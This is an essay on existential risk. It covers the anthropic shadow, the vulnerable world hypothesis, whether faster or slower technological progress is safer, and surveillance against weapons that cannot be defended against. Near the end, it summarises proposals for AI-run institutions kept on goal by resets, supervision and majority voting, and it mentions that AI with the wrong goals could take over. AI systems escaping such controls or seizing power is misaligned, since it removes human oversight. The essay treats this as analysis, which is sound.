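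The estimate also assumes that the next scientist resembles the first 200. A poll of physicists in 1900 might have found broad agreement, but none would have named a nuclear chain reaction, because nobody had yet discovered the atomic nucleus. A low Good-Turing estimate would have shown that the physicists had run out of new dangers to name, even though undiscovered ones remained.

The method is more useful for software, where many people can search the same program independently. If nearly all their reports describe flaws that somebody else also reported, searchers of that kind probably have little left to find.

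### The anthropic shadow

A safe record might be misleading even if the risk never changes, because nobody can find in their own past a catastrophe that would have prevented them from existing. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people therefore underestimate the risk of the worst events.

Ćirković and his co-authors give the example of an enormous volcanic eruption, like that of Toba in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance of such an eruption in a million years, and that humans have a 10 percent chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 worlds like this, 500 have no eruption, and humans survive in 50 of the 500 that do. So only 50 of the 550 worlds with survivors, or about 9 percent, have an eruption in their past. The true risk of 50 percent is 5.5 times as high. The gap grows as eruptions become deadlier, and for an event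 that would certainly kill everyone, they say that we should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history.

They think this bias affects estimates for asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and exploding stars, to the extent that they rely on traces left on Earth. Evidence from elsewhere avoids most of it. For instance, astronomers can estimate the chance of a collision with a black hole from what they know about the stars near the Sun, without using the Earth's survival as evidence.

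The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion about what survivors should believe is probably wrong. Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the bias disappears once people also count their own survival as evidence. Surviving for a long time suggests the risk is low, which cancels the effect of the missing catastrophes.

To see how the two effects cancel, suppose there are also 1,000 quiet worlds, where the chance of an eruption is 10 percent. The survivors don't know which kind of world they live in, so they look at the geological record.

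| | Dangerous worlds | Quiet worlds |
|---|---|---|
| No eruption | 500 | 900 |
| Eruption, and humans survive | 50 | 10 |
| Eruption, and humans die out | 450 | 90 |

Survivors who find no eruption should conclude that there is a 36 percent chance (500 out of 1,400) that their world is dangerous. Survivors who do find one should think their world is five times as likely to be dangerous as safe (50 to 10). Both groups would reach the same conclusions if eruptions never killed anybody, although the second ratio would then be 500 to 100. How deadly the eruptions are makes no difference once people know how many there have been.

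Thomas compares a record with no fatal eruptions to a coin that lands tails 1,000 times in a row, which would make anyone confident that the chance of heads was close to zero. He also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth from a safe distance. She could have seen humanity die out and didn't, so she can clearly treat its survival as evidence that the risk is low. Thomas thinks people on Earth should draw the same conclusion, because they have essentially the same evidence.

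Toby Crisford made much the same case earlier in a forum post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, using a game of Russian roulette. You pick one of two guns at random, one that fires 999 times out of 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. If you survive the first round, you can keep your gun or switch for the second. A player who always keeps the gun has about a 50 percent chance of surviving both rounds, compared with about 0.1 percent for one who always switches. Yet someone who believes that survival is no evidence, because the dead can't observe anything, would have no reason to prefer either gun.

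Crisford found one way to defend the anthropic shadow. It requires a universe with many inhabited planets, and people have to reason as if they were picked at random from only those observers who live at the same point in their own planet's history. He considers that choice of group arbitrary, and he isn't sure what "the same point" would mean for aliens. Some philosophers would also dispute Thomas's premise about how people should reason if they didn't know who or where they were. The question isn't completely settled, but the roulette example makes it hard to believe that survival is no evidence of lower risk.

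If Thomas is right, the rule of three applies to fatal events too. The universe is about 13.7 billion years old, so he can say with 95 percent confidence that vacuum decay happens in our region at most once every 4.5 billion years on average. Tegmark and Bostrom's more complicated method, which doesn't rely on our survival, gives a weaker limit of once every 2.5 billion years at the same confidence. Thomas's view would also mean that Tabarrok's record of war deaths is some evidence, though weak, and that the commenter who dismissed it because nobody could have recorded a fatal change went too far.

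None of this helps much with inventions that don't exist yet. Ćirković and colleagues note that deep history generally reveals little about human-made dangers, and Thomas says we have little evidence about new kinds of catastrophe.

### Dangers that nobody has the science to see

If the inhabitants of Nielsen's imaginary planet, with its magnesium sand and carbon dioxide air, went a million years without a fire, the rule of three would put the yearly risk below 3 in a million. That estimate might be accurate while they knew no chemistry. But once they learned how to make oxygen and a strong spark, the danger would come from what somebody chose to do, and the million years without a fire would be no evidence about that. They also couldn't have listed fire as a danger to look out for, because without the chemistry the idea would have seemed absurd.

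Something similar happened on Earth with the atomic bomb. Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American military officer of the Second World War, had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, yet he said the bomb "will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives". Nielsen doesn't think this was stupid. Leahy's expertise was in chemical explosives. The Hiroshima bomb worked by bringing together two lumps of metal, each small enough for one person to carry, and nothing in ordinary experience suggests that this would destroy a city.

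Nielsen also argues that people's views about undiscovered dangers depend heavily on their field. Physicists, chemists and biologists have seen simple rules produce things nobody expected, such as superfluids and nuclear chain reactions, so they tend to take the possibility of another surprise seriously. An economist may not have that intuition, but may have a better sense of how people respond to a threat. The results of an expert poll therefore depend partly on which fields the experts come from.

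A safe past is even weaker evidence of future safety because people don't search at random, as Nielsen's example of ice-nine illustrates. Suppose a lock has ten dials, each with ten digits. Someone trying one random combination per second would need about 160 years on average to open it. Someone who can feel a click when a dial reaches the right digit would need at most 100 tries, or less than two minutes. A century of failed guesses is good evidence that guessing doesn't work, but not that someone who can feel the clicks would fail. Natural processes over billions of years have been like the random guesses, while scientists are learning to detect when they are getting closer to what they are looking for.

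Nielsen concludes that nobody can test the vulnerable world hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns every technology that could exist, in every combination, and there are too many to explore. Even if somebody invented a cheap device that wiped out humanity, that would show only that catastrophe was possible, not that it had been nearly inevitable. He still thinks people can judge the hypothesis more or less plausible from what they know about fire, pandemics and nuclear weapons. That seems right, but such a judgment could never justify announcing that the last danger had been found.

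### A map of possible technologies

Rather than count draws from the urn, Ćirković proposes in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that researchers map the whole tree of possible technologies, identify the catastrophic ones, Bostrom's "black balls", and avoid developing them. Many strategy games use a similar tree to show which inventions a player needs before getting gunpowder or steam engines. Ćirković objects that Bostrom treats invention as essentially random, when each technology grows out of others by steps that people can describe.

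He compares the task to repairing a car. A driver who knows nothing about engines sees thousands of parts, any of which might have failed. A good mechanic doesn't know every part in detail either, but knows what each group of parts does and which ones tend to break. The analogy leaves out that mechanics learn this from many cars that broke down, and we have no comparable set of ruined civilizations to study.

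Forecasters already use expert surveys, patent analysis and simulations to predict technology in single industries, such as aerospace. To find black balls, they would also need exploratory engineering, the practice of working out what known physics would allow long before anybody can build it. The early warning about mirror bacteria shows that this can work well.

Ćirković anticipates the objection that the map would be too complex to draw, because a technology that nobody has predicted probably has only weak links to present knowledge. He replies that experts have often been wrong about what was impossible. The philosopher Auguste Comte thought nobody would ever learn what the stars are made of, and Orville Wright said no airplane would fly from New York to Paris. Ćirković admits that such examples don't prove the map is possible, but he thinks they put the burden of proof on the skeptics.

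The examples seem to me to count against him at least as much as for him. Comte and Wright were both trying to predict what lay ahead on the tree, and Wright was wrong about a technology he had helped invent. A map of the tree would depend on similar predictions, so it could be wrong too.

A method for identifying dangerous technologies would also have to be extremely accurate to show that none were left. Suppose there are 10 million possible technologies, of which 10 are black balls. A method that recognized 99 percent of the black balls and wrongly flagged only 1 percent of the other technologies would raise about 100,000 false alarms. It would still have about a 10 percent chance of missing at least one black ball. This calculation also treats each technology separately, but some may be dangerous only in combination, and 10,000 technologies form about 50 million pairs and 167 billion groups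 of three.

A mature civilization would have a better chance of knowing that it had found the last danger. If it knew all the fundamental laws of physics, it wouldn't be surprised by something like the discovery of the atomic nucleus. But it could know those laws without knowing everything they allow, just as people know every rule of chess but don't know whether White can force a win. It would also need to keep revising its list of known dangers, because how dangerous a technology is depends on its surroundings.

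An incomplete map could still help people decide which materials to guard and which defenses to build first. It would be most reliable where the science is already mature.

### Does looking for dangers create them?

Identifying a catastrophic technology in advance can also alert others to the possibility. Ćirković notes that Szilard's idea of a nuclear chain reaction owed something to H. G. Wells, whose novel *The World Set Free* had described atomic warfare in 1914. He uses the example to defend fiction as a forecasting tool, but it also shows that a warning can help bring about the danger it describes. The book was also part of the reason Szilard was unusually worried about the bomb.

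Nielsen compares this to folk tales in which saying a demon's true name summons it. The physicist who worked out a crude bomb after reading Ted Taylor's interview had learned little more than that a simple design existed. Nielsen thinks something similar happened with AI, where early warnings about its dangers seem to have inspired several ambitious people to found what are now leading companies in the field.

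Public warnings can also alert terrorists to a danger. In a 1999 memo, Ayman al-Zawahiri, then a leader of al-Qaeda's allies in Egypt, wrote that his side had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. The group's attempts to make one failed, which suggests that knowing about a danger is often far from enough to be able to use it. The warnings would have mattered more if the weapons really had been easy to make.

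Scientists who look for dangers may also find it hard to stop at the right point. The obvious way to prove that a simple and catastrophic recipe exists is to find one. Nielsen admits that he finds this puzzle extremely interesting, but he thinks scientists should resist the temptation to solve it.

Whether it is better to look for a danger depends largely on how likely other people are to find it. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that somebody will discover a certain weapon and cause a catastrophe with it. Researchers who look for it first have a 10 percent chance of leaking it and causing the same catastrophe. If they don't leak it, they prepare defenses that halve the original risk. Looking then reduces the total risk from 50 percent to about 33 percent. But if the original risk were only 5 percent, looking would raise it to about 12 percent.

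The best dangers to look for are those that others will probably find soon, but researchers often can't tell which these are until they have found them. If the technological completion conjecture is true, somebody will eventually find every important danger. That strengthens the case for looking, but researchers who find one early might have to keep it secret for centuries.

Researchers can avoid some of this problem by testing defenses instead of inventing weapons. An engineer can check that an air filter catches particles of every size without designing a virus, and publishing the result gives attackers very little help.

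## Is it safer to approach technological maturity quickly or slowly?

Even if technological maturity would be safe, civilization has to survive until it gets there. Moving quickly shortens the time civilization is exposed to the dangers people have already discovered, but it also brings the next ones sooner.

### Drawing more balls at once

Because Tabarrok thinks every danger probably has an antidote, he argues that people should invent as widely and quickly as they can. His simplest example is an urn with two balls, a black one that destroys civilization and a white one that disarms the black one. If people draw one ball at a time, they have a 50 percent chance of drawing the black one first. If they draw both at once, they are safe. If they draw neither, they keep their present technology until a natural disaster kills them. He argues that even a 50 percent chance of an extremely long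 future is worth more than drawing neither.

Drawing several balls at once helps much less when the urn is large. If it holds 1,000 balls, including one danger and its antidote, people who draw ten at a time have a 49.5 percent chance of getting the danger first, because the two rarely come out in the same handful. To cut the chance to 25 percent, they would have to draw 500 at a time. Drawing several at once would help more if the same research tended to produce both a danger and its antidote.

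His argument about speed is stronger. Suppose a danger will arrive in 10 years and a defense against it in 30, leaving civilization exposed for 20 years. If all research goes twice as fast, they arrive in 5 and 15 years, and civilization is exposed for 10. With a 5 percent risk of a catastrophe in each exposed year, the chance of avoiding one rises from 36 to 60 percent.

Both arguments hold only if every danger has an antidote. If a danger has none, faster research only makes the catastrophe happen sooner. Speed also can't help against a technology that destroys civilization as soon as somebody tries it.

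### Time spent at each level of technology

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, give a more general argument for speed. In their first model, the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is. The total risk is then a sum over all levels of technology:

total risk = sum of (hazard rate at each level × time spent at that level)

Faster progress shortens the time spent at each level of technology without changing the yearly risk at that level. Suppose civilization has to pass through three stages of 100 years each before it is safe, with yearly risks of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 percent. The total risk, added up over all 300 years, is 0.5, so the chance of survival is e^(−0.5), or 61 percent. At double speed, the total is 0.25 and the chance of survival is 78 percent. People living through the faster version might well think it was a mistake, because the most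 dangerous stage would begin 50 years earlier.

This argument works if maturity is perfectly safe, because the total risk is then finite. But if maturity leaves even a small constant risk, catastrophe will come eventually at any speed, and hurrying could make it come sooner. A commenter on the forum post *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x-risk and growth* worries about a civilization that faces low risk now but a high peak later. Suppose the yearly risk is 0.01 percent today, and reaching safety means going through a century at 1 percent. Civilization has a 37 percent chance of surviving that century, the same as its chance of surviving 10,000 years at today's risk. Someone who wants civilization to last 1,000 years should therefore prefer to stay at today's risk, but going on is better if the goal is a million years.

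### Growing rich enough to pay for safety

Nothing in that model explains why advanced technology would be safer. One possible explanation is that richer people are willing to pay more to stay alive. Aschenbrenner (2019), in a first draft also called *Existential Risk and Growth*, built a model around this idea, which he kept in his 2020 version. The hazard rate in the 2019 draft is

hazard rate = δ × C^ε / H^β

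C is total consumption, H is the total amount of safety goods (anything from laboratory protection to arms treaties), and δ is a constant. The exponent ε measures how strongly consumption raises the risk, and β measures how strongly safety goods reduce it.

If society devotes a fixed share of its resources to safety, consumption (C) and safety goods (H) grow together, and the risk rises whenever ε is larger than β. In Aschenbrenner's simulation ε is 0.4 and β is 0.3, so doubling both C and H raises the risk by about 7 percent. To keep the risk constant while consumption doubled, safety goods would have to grow by a factor of about 2.5. He thinks ε is probably larger than β, because over the past century the risk seems to have grown even though the share of output spent on safety seems to have grown too. He says he found no good data on that spending.

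Whether people shift enough resources to safety depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as they get richer, which economists measure with a number called γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. If γ is 1.5, each doubling adds about 30 percent less than the one before. Extra consumption then matters less and less compared with staying alive, so people give up a growing share of their consumption for safety. The yearly risk rises while they are poor and spend little on safety, peaks, and then falls. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve.

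In the 2024 paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let a society choose how much consumption to give up for safety, and find that it has some chance of surviving forever only if γ is greater than 1. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard rate falls as 1/t, which is too slow for lasting survival. If γ is less than 1, the hazard rate levels off above zero. The result holds even for people who care very little about the distant future. Most estimates put γ above 1, but the model also assumes that a society could reduce its risk by holding consumption constant and spending all further growth on safety. If even that didn't work, catastrophe would be unavoidable.

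Faster growth helps in this model partly because people become rich, and therefore careful, sooner. In his 2019 simulation, Aschenbrenner doubled population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year for 30 years, which sped up research. The long-run chance of survival rose from 19.3 to 20.8 percent, even though the yearly risk climbed faster at first. But when 40 years of faster population growth gave way to 40 years of none, the chance of survival fell by 0.17 percentage points, because society took extra risks without ending up any richer in the long run.

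The 2024 simulation also starts from a yearly risk of 0.1 percent today, but civilization's chance of survival is 65 percent, and jumping ahead ten years raises it by only 0.7 percentage points. The risk peaks in about 25 years, compared with centuries in the 2019 version. The two versions differ too much for their figures to be used as forecasts, so the figures are only illustrations.

### How the Kuznets curve could fail

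Thorstad objects that most of the risk comes from dangerous technology, not consumption. This objection applies less to the 2024 model, where technology itself raises the hazard rate. The assumption that society chooses the best policy is harder to defend. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of the 2019 draft, points out that countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that the curve might not appear if AI systems with fixed goals take over before anyone recognizes how dangerous growth has become.

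Safety research might also be too slow. In Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft, catastrophe becomes inevitable if ε is too much larger than β. The limit depends on how quickly returns to research diminish. Under his most optimistic estimate, ε can be up to three times β, and under his most pessimistic, only one and a half times. He notes that Bloom and colleagues' evidence of falling research productivity points toward the pessimistic end.

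In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's models, technology improves forever. If it instead matures and stops improving, the hazard rate stays at whatever level it has reached. Even a slowdown can be fatal, because with the values in their simulation, lasting survival requires technology to grow faster than the fifth power of time. In Bloom and colleagues' growth model, a constant research effort makes technology grow only as about the 0.3 power. So the Kuznets curve alone wouldn't make a mature civilization safe. It would also need defenses good enough to bring the hazard rate practically to zero.

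### When discovery itself is the danger

Another commenter, in a copy of the same discussion, imagines growth stopping for 1,000 years. He would expect risk to fall nearly to zero because nobody would be inventing dangerous new technologies. He is right if all the risk is step risk, which comes from making discoveries rather than living with them.

Going faster can then raise or lower the total risk. If doubling the number of experiments per year doubles the yearly risk, the total stays the same, because the higher risk lasts half as long. If it quadruples the yearly risk, perhaps because hurried researchers are careless, the total doubles. If the yearly risk less than doubles, the total falls.

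Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that safety policy strengthens the case for speed. Once society has begun to sacrifice consumption for safety, the values in their simulation imply that doubling the speed of discovery lowers total risk unless it multiplies the yearly risk, before any extra precautions, by more than 32. This result is hard to believe, and they warn that their model exaggerates how easily one precaution can cover many experiments. Testing sewage for new diseases protects people from any number of laboratories, but other precautions, such as safety equipment, have to be repeated in every laboratory.

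In reality, people face risks from old technologies and new ones together. Suppose the total risk is

0.4/v + 0.1 × v

where v is the speed of progress compared with today. The first part comes from existing dangers, which civilization escapes sooner at higher speeds, and the second from careless experiments. At today's speed the total is 0.5. It falls to 0.4 at double speed, returns to 0.5 at four times today's speed, and reaches 0.85 at half speed. In the 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest speed is typically above zero and may easily be high. But that doesn't tell anyone whether it is above or below the present speed, because nobody has measured the two parts.

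### Gambling on growth

In the simplest model in *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones makes the opposite assumption, that the risk of extinction disappears when society stops using AI. Until then, AI speeds up growth but carries a yearly risk of extinction. If AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year and has a 1 percent yearly chance of killing everyone, people should stop using it when a year of life becomes worth more than ten times a year's consumption. At that point, a 1 percent chance of death outweighs 10 percent more consumption.

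If the ratio starts at six, the answer depends mostly on γ. With γ at 1, people should keep going for 40 years, which carries a 33 percent chance of extinction but would make them about 55 times richer if they survived. With γ at 2, they should stop after four or five years, having taken a risk of about 4 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that a high γ makes growth safer in the long run, while in Jones's model it is a reason to give up growth early. These findings are compatible because richer people value safety more in both models, but the models differ on whether stopping growth makes people safe.

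People would accept a larger gamble if AI also cured diseases. Someone who cared only about living as long as possible would accept up to a 50 percent chance of immediate extinction in return for doubling their life expectancy. This calculation leaves out everyone who would have been born later, so it can't justify the gamble to anyone who thinks those people matter.

Jones also estimates how much people should spend on reducing the risk, based on what they already pay to avoid smaller dangers. American government agencies typically value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, eliminating a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's annual output per person. A program that removed a tenth of the risk would still be worth $10,000 per person. So even people who don't care about distant generations have a reason to spend far more on safety,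 if they can find measures that work.

### Defenses that take time

The best argument for going slowly is that some defenses depend more on the passage of time than on technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the hazard rate rises with the level of technology, but safety measures divide it by (1 + t)² at time t, however fast technology advances. If technology stays at a level of 1, the chance of surviving forever is 37 percent. If it grows as the square root of 1 + t, the chance is 14 percent, and if it grows in proportion to 1 + t, the chance is zero.

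Institutions often take much longer to secure a technology than engineers take to build it. The first nuclear bombs exploded in 1945, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty didn't come into force until 1970. In the 1960s the American government began to require electronic locks on nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorized use. Sandberg notes that military resentment delayed the locks for years, and that officers may have set the codes to all zeros.

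This weakens Tabarrok's argument about speed. In the earlier example, civilization was exposed for 20 years between a danger and its antidote. Suppose that 15 of those years go to building factories, training people and passing laws, none of which happens faster when research does. Doubling the speed of research then shortens the exposure only from 20 years to 17.5, and the chance of getting through rises from 36 to 41 percent rather than to 60 percent.

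Slowing down helps only if people use the extra years to prepare, and governments often ignore a danger until it is close. Even a short delay can require a large cut in research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on pacing AI, gives a formula for how long a milestone takes when a fixed share of growing resources goes to research. If resources grow by 30 percent a year and progress is proportional to research, halving the share delays a milestone that was 10 years away by only 2.5 years. If resources grow by 2 percent a year, the delay is about 8 years.

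AI could speed up research much more than it speeds up institutions. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI able to do research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. That would strengthen Tabarrok's case wherever AI could also build and distribute the defenses, since a 20-year gap between a danger and its antidote might shrink to one year. But if a century of progress took five years, a delay as long as the 25 years between the first nuclear bombs and the Non-Proliferation Treaty would contain five centuries' worth of discoveries. AI might speed up negotiation and lawmaking too, although people would still need time to decide whether to trust the results. If dangerous technologies began to arrive before the defenses against them, there would also be very little time to correct the order, so people would have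 to prepare the most important defenses beforehand.

### Changing the order of discovery

People can speed up some technologies while slowing down others. Bostrom proposed differential technology development, which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them.

Suppose that each year people have about a 5 percent chance of discovering a certain danger and the same chance of discovering its antidote. While they have discovered the danger but not the antidote, the risk of catastrophe is also about 5 percent a year.

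| Change in research | Danger comes first | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 25% |
| Both twice as fast | 50% | 17% |
| Both half as fast | 50% | 33% |
| Only the antidote twice as fast | 33% | 11% |
| Only the danger half as fast | 33% | 17% |

Tabarrok is right that speeding up everything helps in this example, but speeding up only the antidote helps more. Delaying only the danger helps as much as doubling the speed of both, and is much better if the antidote turns out to be impossible. In that case, catastrophe would come after 60 years on average if only the danger were delayed, 40 if nothing changed, and 30 if all research went twice as fast.

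Sandberg's example of a better order, vaccines before long sea voyages, is plausible because inoculation needed no advanced science. People in China were inoculating against smallpox by 1549 and perhaps centuries earlier. He also suggests that space rockets could have come before nuclear weapons, so that some people might already have been living on other planets when the first bomb was built. This example is less convincing because self-supporting settlements in space would have needed a lot of advanced science, and the same rockets could have carried the bombs.

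Cryptographers are trying to replace the codes that a large quantum computer could break, and to do so before anyone builds one. They know fairly precisely what the attack will be, but such foresight is unusual. Sandberg tells how Soviet censors in the 1960s saw no military value in the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that don't reflect radar, so they let him publish it. American engineers translated it and used it to design stealth bombers. If censors during the Cold War missed its military use, other people will make similar mistakes about which research to delay.

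Mistakes like this matter less when people are speeding up defenses. Work on a defense can begin once a single funder sees that it is useful, whereas delaying a dangerous technology requires everyone who could develop it to hold back. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that a few years' lead might matter if transformative AI could arrive soon.

Delay sometimes works, mostly for the conspicuous or unwanted technologies that Sandberg found easiest to ban. In 1995 governments agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them in battle, and interest in such weapons has stayed low. But in the same decade the American government tried to stop strong encryption from spreading abroad and largely failed, because software is easy to copy. Sandberg also observes that bans affect research more than they affect technologies already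 in use, since most scientists work openly and depend on funding.

Tabarrok worries that bans mainly stop the people who obey them. If the United Nations banned laser enrichment of uranium, companies such as GE and Hitachi would give up using the method for nuclear power, while North Korea might carry on making weapons. A badly aimed ban could also stop research that would have led to an antidote. These are good reasons to keep bans narrow, but they don't show that North Korea would develop the method as quickly without help from companies and universities elsewhere.

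Bans are least likely to hold for the technologies that most need them. For example, a method of making a deadly pathogen with cheap equipment in a small room would be easy to hide and copy. Sandberg predicts that somebody will eventually develop technologies like this even if they are illegal, because any large group of people contains a few who ignore the rules.

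## If some attacks can never be blocked, can policing take the place of defense?

Suppose a civilization reaches technological maturity and still has no defense against one of its weapons, perhaps a pathogen that anybody could make in a small room and that gets past every filter and vaccine. Bostrom calls this a permanent vulnerability. To survive, the civilization has to make sure nobody ever uses the weapon.

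Bostrom considers four ways to protect a civilization from attacks it can't block. It would be too late for a technologically mature civilization to give up technological development, and he thinks a complete halt before maturity would itself be an existential catastrophe. Changing people's motives might fail unless it reached every person willing to destroy civilization. He has more hope for preventive policing and global governance, which together would take the world out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition."

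### What policing and governance could prevent

Bostrom's remedy for weapons like easy nukes is preventive policing. Since the threat of punishment wouldn't deter every attacker, the police would have to notice the preparations and step in.

Policing would do little to prevent a safe first strike, because the danger comes from governments themselves. It might even make wars worse, since the bloodiest wars depended on governments that were good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their citizens. The remedy is global governance. A world authority could order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons and send inspectors to check. It might also keep some weapons itself in case a state cheated.

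Global governance would also help when many people each do a little of the damage, as with greenhouse gases. A world authority could make every state regulate its polluters without watching them minute by minute, because the gases take years to build up and a few cheats wouldn't matter. But a pathogen that could kill billions after a single release would require global governance as well as close policing, because some states might refuse to monitor their citizens, perhaps to protect a constitutional right to privacy.

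Bostrom calls his example of very strong policing the "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, and its cameras and microphones record all the time. AI software examines the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to a human "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. The Orwellian names are deliberate. He calculates that the system would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output, and it might pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime.

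Bostrom doesn't say that anyone should build such a surveillance system. It could protect despots from rebellion, and a world government controlled by a bad ideology might never let anyone try an alternative. He also admits that stronger policing or governance could in theory leave civilization more vulnerable overall. He concludes only that the vulnerable world hypothesis gives people a reason to want stronger policing and governance, with a strength roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability.

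### How often the police could fail

How reliable policing must be depends on how much damage one attack can do. Suppose that 8,000 people each try once to destroy civilization, and that the police have a 99.9 percent chance of stopping each attempt. On average, eight will succeed. Civilization will probably survive if each success destroys one city, but if a single success is enough to end civilization, the chance that every attempt fails is only about 1 in 3,000.

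For a 99 percent chance of stopping all 8,000, the police could fail no more than once in 800,000 attempts. Each generation would also bring new attackers. To keep the same 99 percent chance over a million years, or about 33,000 generations, the police could fail no more than once in about 27 billion attempts.

States might try to lock up likely attackers in advance. Bostrom suggests that after easy nukes had destroyed a few great cities, the public would probably accept imprisoning 100 innocent people for every real plotter. If one person in a million were a plotter, there would be about 8,000 plotters worldwide, and that ratio would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners, less than a tenth of the world's current prison population. But even that ratio would be hard to achieve when plotters are so rare. A test that caught 99 percent of plotters and wrongly flagged 1 percent of everyone else would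 flag 80 million innocent people, about 10,000 for every plotter.

One argument for surveillance over imprisonment is that watching what people do should be more accurate than predicting what they will do. Bostrom also mentions milder versions, in which only people on a list of suspects would have to wear the tags or stay away from dangerous equipment. These would miss any attacker who had never looked suspicious.

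### An institution that could last for millions of years

No human institution has kept watch for close to a million years. Rulers die, rebels and invaders overthrow governments, and officials lose interest in dangers they have never seen. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, argues that AI could remove most of these causes of change. It assumes that AI systems can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. It concludes that if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up an institution run by such systems, the institution could pursue a fixed goal, such as enforcing a ban on weapons of mass destruction, for at least millions of years and perhaps trillions. The paper claims only that this is feasible and doesn't predict that anyone will do it.

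The institution would have to preserve the meaning of its goal. It could store AI minds that understood the goal in detail, or digital copies of its founders' minds, with backups in many places, and consult them about difficult cases.

AI systems that police attacks would have to keep pursuing that goal, but they learn as they work, and what they learn might change their values. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest regularly resetting the systems to earlier versions, having trusted versions supervise the more experienced ones, and letting many systems vote on important decisions. If each of five systems had an independent 1 percent chance of misjudging a case, the majority would be wrong about once in 100,000 cases. With fifteen systems, it would be wrong less than once in a trillion cases.

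But copies of the same system might not make independent mistakes, so an argument that misled one could mislead them all. A very cautious institution could keep its systems away from such arguments, even if that meant halting progress in philosophy. Finnveden and his co-authors are less sure about this step than about storing the goal, because they can't rule out every source of drift. The step also requires AI systems that reliably pursue the goals they are given, and nobody yet knows how to build them. If people don't learn how in time, the three expect that AI systems with the wrong goals would probably end up ruling the world.

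Finally, the institution would have to stop others from overthrowing it. *AGI and Lock-in* describes how Japan, while fairly isolated, almost completely suppressed the use of guns for a time, then rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. (Historians dispute how thorough the suppression was.) A worldwide institution would face no such outside threat unless it met aliens. To guard against internal threats, it could assign an AI system to watch each person, and its military dominance would make rebellion very difficult.

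The cost of this surveillance would depend on the price of computing. In 2022, renting processors roughly as powerful as a human brain cost about $10 an hour, according to *AGI and Lock-in*. At that price, watching one person around the clock would cost about $88,000 a year, and watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion, roughly six times the world's output. But the price of computing has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. It would have to fall by a factor of about 630 to reach Bostrom's figure of $140 a year, which would take 11 years at the fastest of these rates and 36 at the slowest.

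Finnveden and his co-authors doubt that the institution would need to watch everyone so closely. It would mainly have to control weapons of mass destruction and stop people from leaving to build a rival civilization in space. They say preventing worldwide destruction might take extensive surveillance, but any civilization that wanted to survive would then need it too.

Their main uncertainty about this part of the argument is cybersecurity. If power were very centralized, a hack might cause worldwide problems that it couldn't cause in a more divided world. For example, an attacker who took over a global surveillance network could turn it against the people it was meant to protect.

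They are most confident about a civilization that stays on Earth for millions of years, because it could stop changing. Leaving aliens aside, they also think it more likely than not that a society could be made to last a trillion years. They think the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20 percent.

### What maturity adds

Until technological maturity, new dangers keep appearing, and any of them might cause a catastrophe before the police learn to recognize it. At maturity, the list of capabilities to forbid stops growing, so this part of the risk ends.

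Maturity would also solve a problem of timing. Bostrom argues that states might have to build surveillance systems before they know what they are looking for, because the first attack could come within days or even hours of a discovery. They could leave the systems mostly switched off until such a discovery, but he concedes that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government could start using them at once. A mature civilization would already know its most dangerous capabilities, so it could monitor the equipment they require and otherwise leave people alone. As a present-day example, Bostrom suggests having a few closely monitored companies make DNA for everyone, instead of letting people buy machines to make their own.

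Such narrow monitoring would be harder if everyone owned a machine that could make almost anything. Attackers could also keep looking for new designs and new ways around the controls, even after all the important capabilities had been found. The police would have to keep updating their methods, though probably less often than before.

Rulers would face fewer surprises too. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* notes that past inventions changed people's values and institutions. Agriculture encouraged hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. At maturity, such changes would stop. Finnveden and his co-authors add that values might then stabilize without special effort if people also stopped dying of old age and AI systems could serve any goal equally well. Unusual values would then no longer put anyone at a disadvantage, an idea they link to AI researcher Paul Christiano's proposal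 to decouple deliberation from competition. This stability would help a government keep a dangerous weapon under control, but it would also help a tyranny stay in power, because no new invention would upset it.

Policing would not remove the weapon. The civilization would have to manage the danger permanently, a much weaker result than optimists about technological maturity expect. This could still amount to existential security in Ord's sense if it kept the risk low.

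To last indefinitely, though, the civilization would have to keep making failures rarer, and even a failure rate that fell as 1/t would not fall fast enough. The police could learn from the plots they stopped, but as plots became rarer, there would be less to learn from.

### Would a world state be worse than the weapon?

Some critics doubt that the danger is great enough to justify such measures. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 blog post, the economist Robin Hanson writes that he has yet to see data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more harm. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people today than one could 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Sandberg, who had looked for a trend in the damage that small actors can do and found no strong one.

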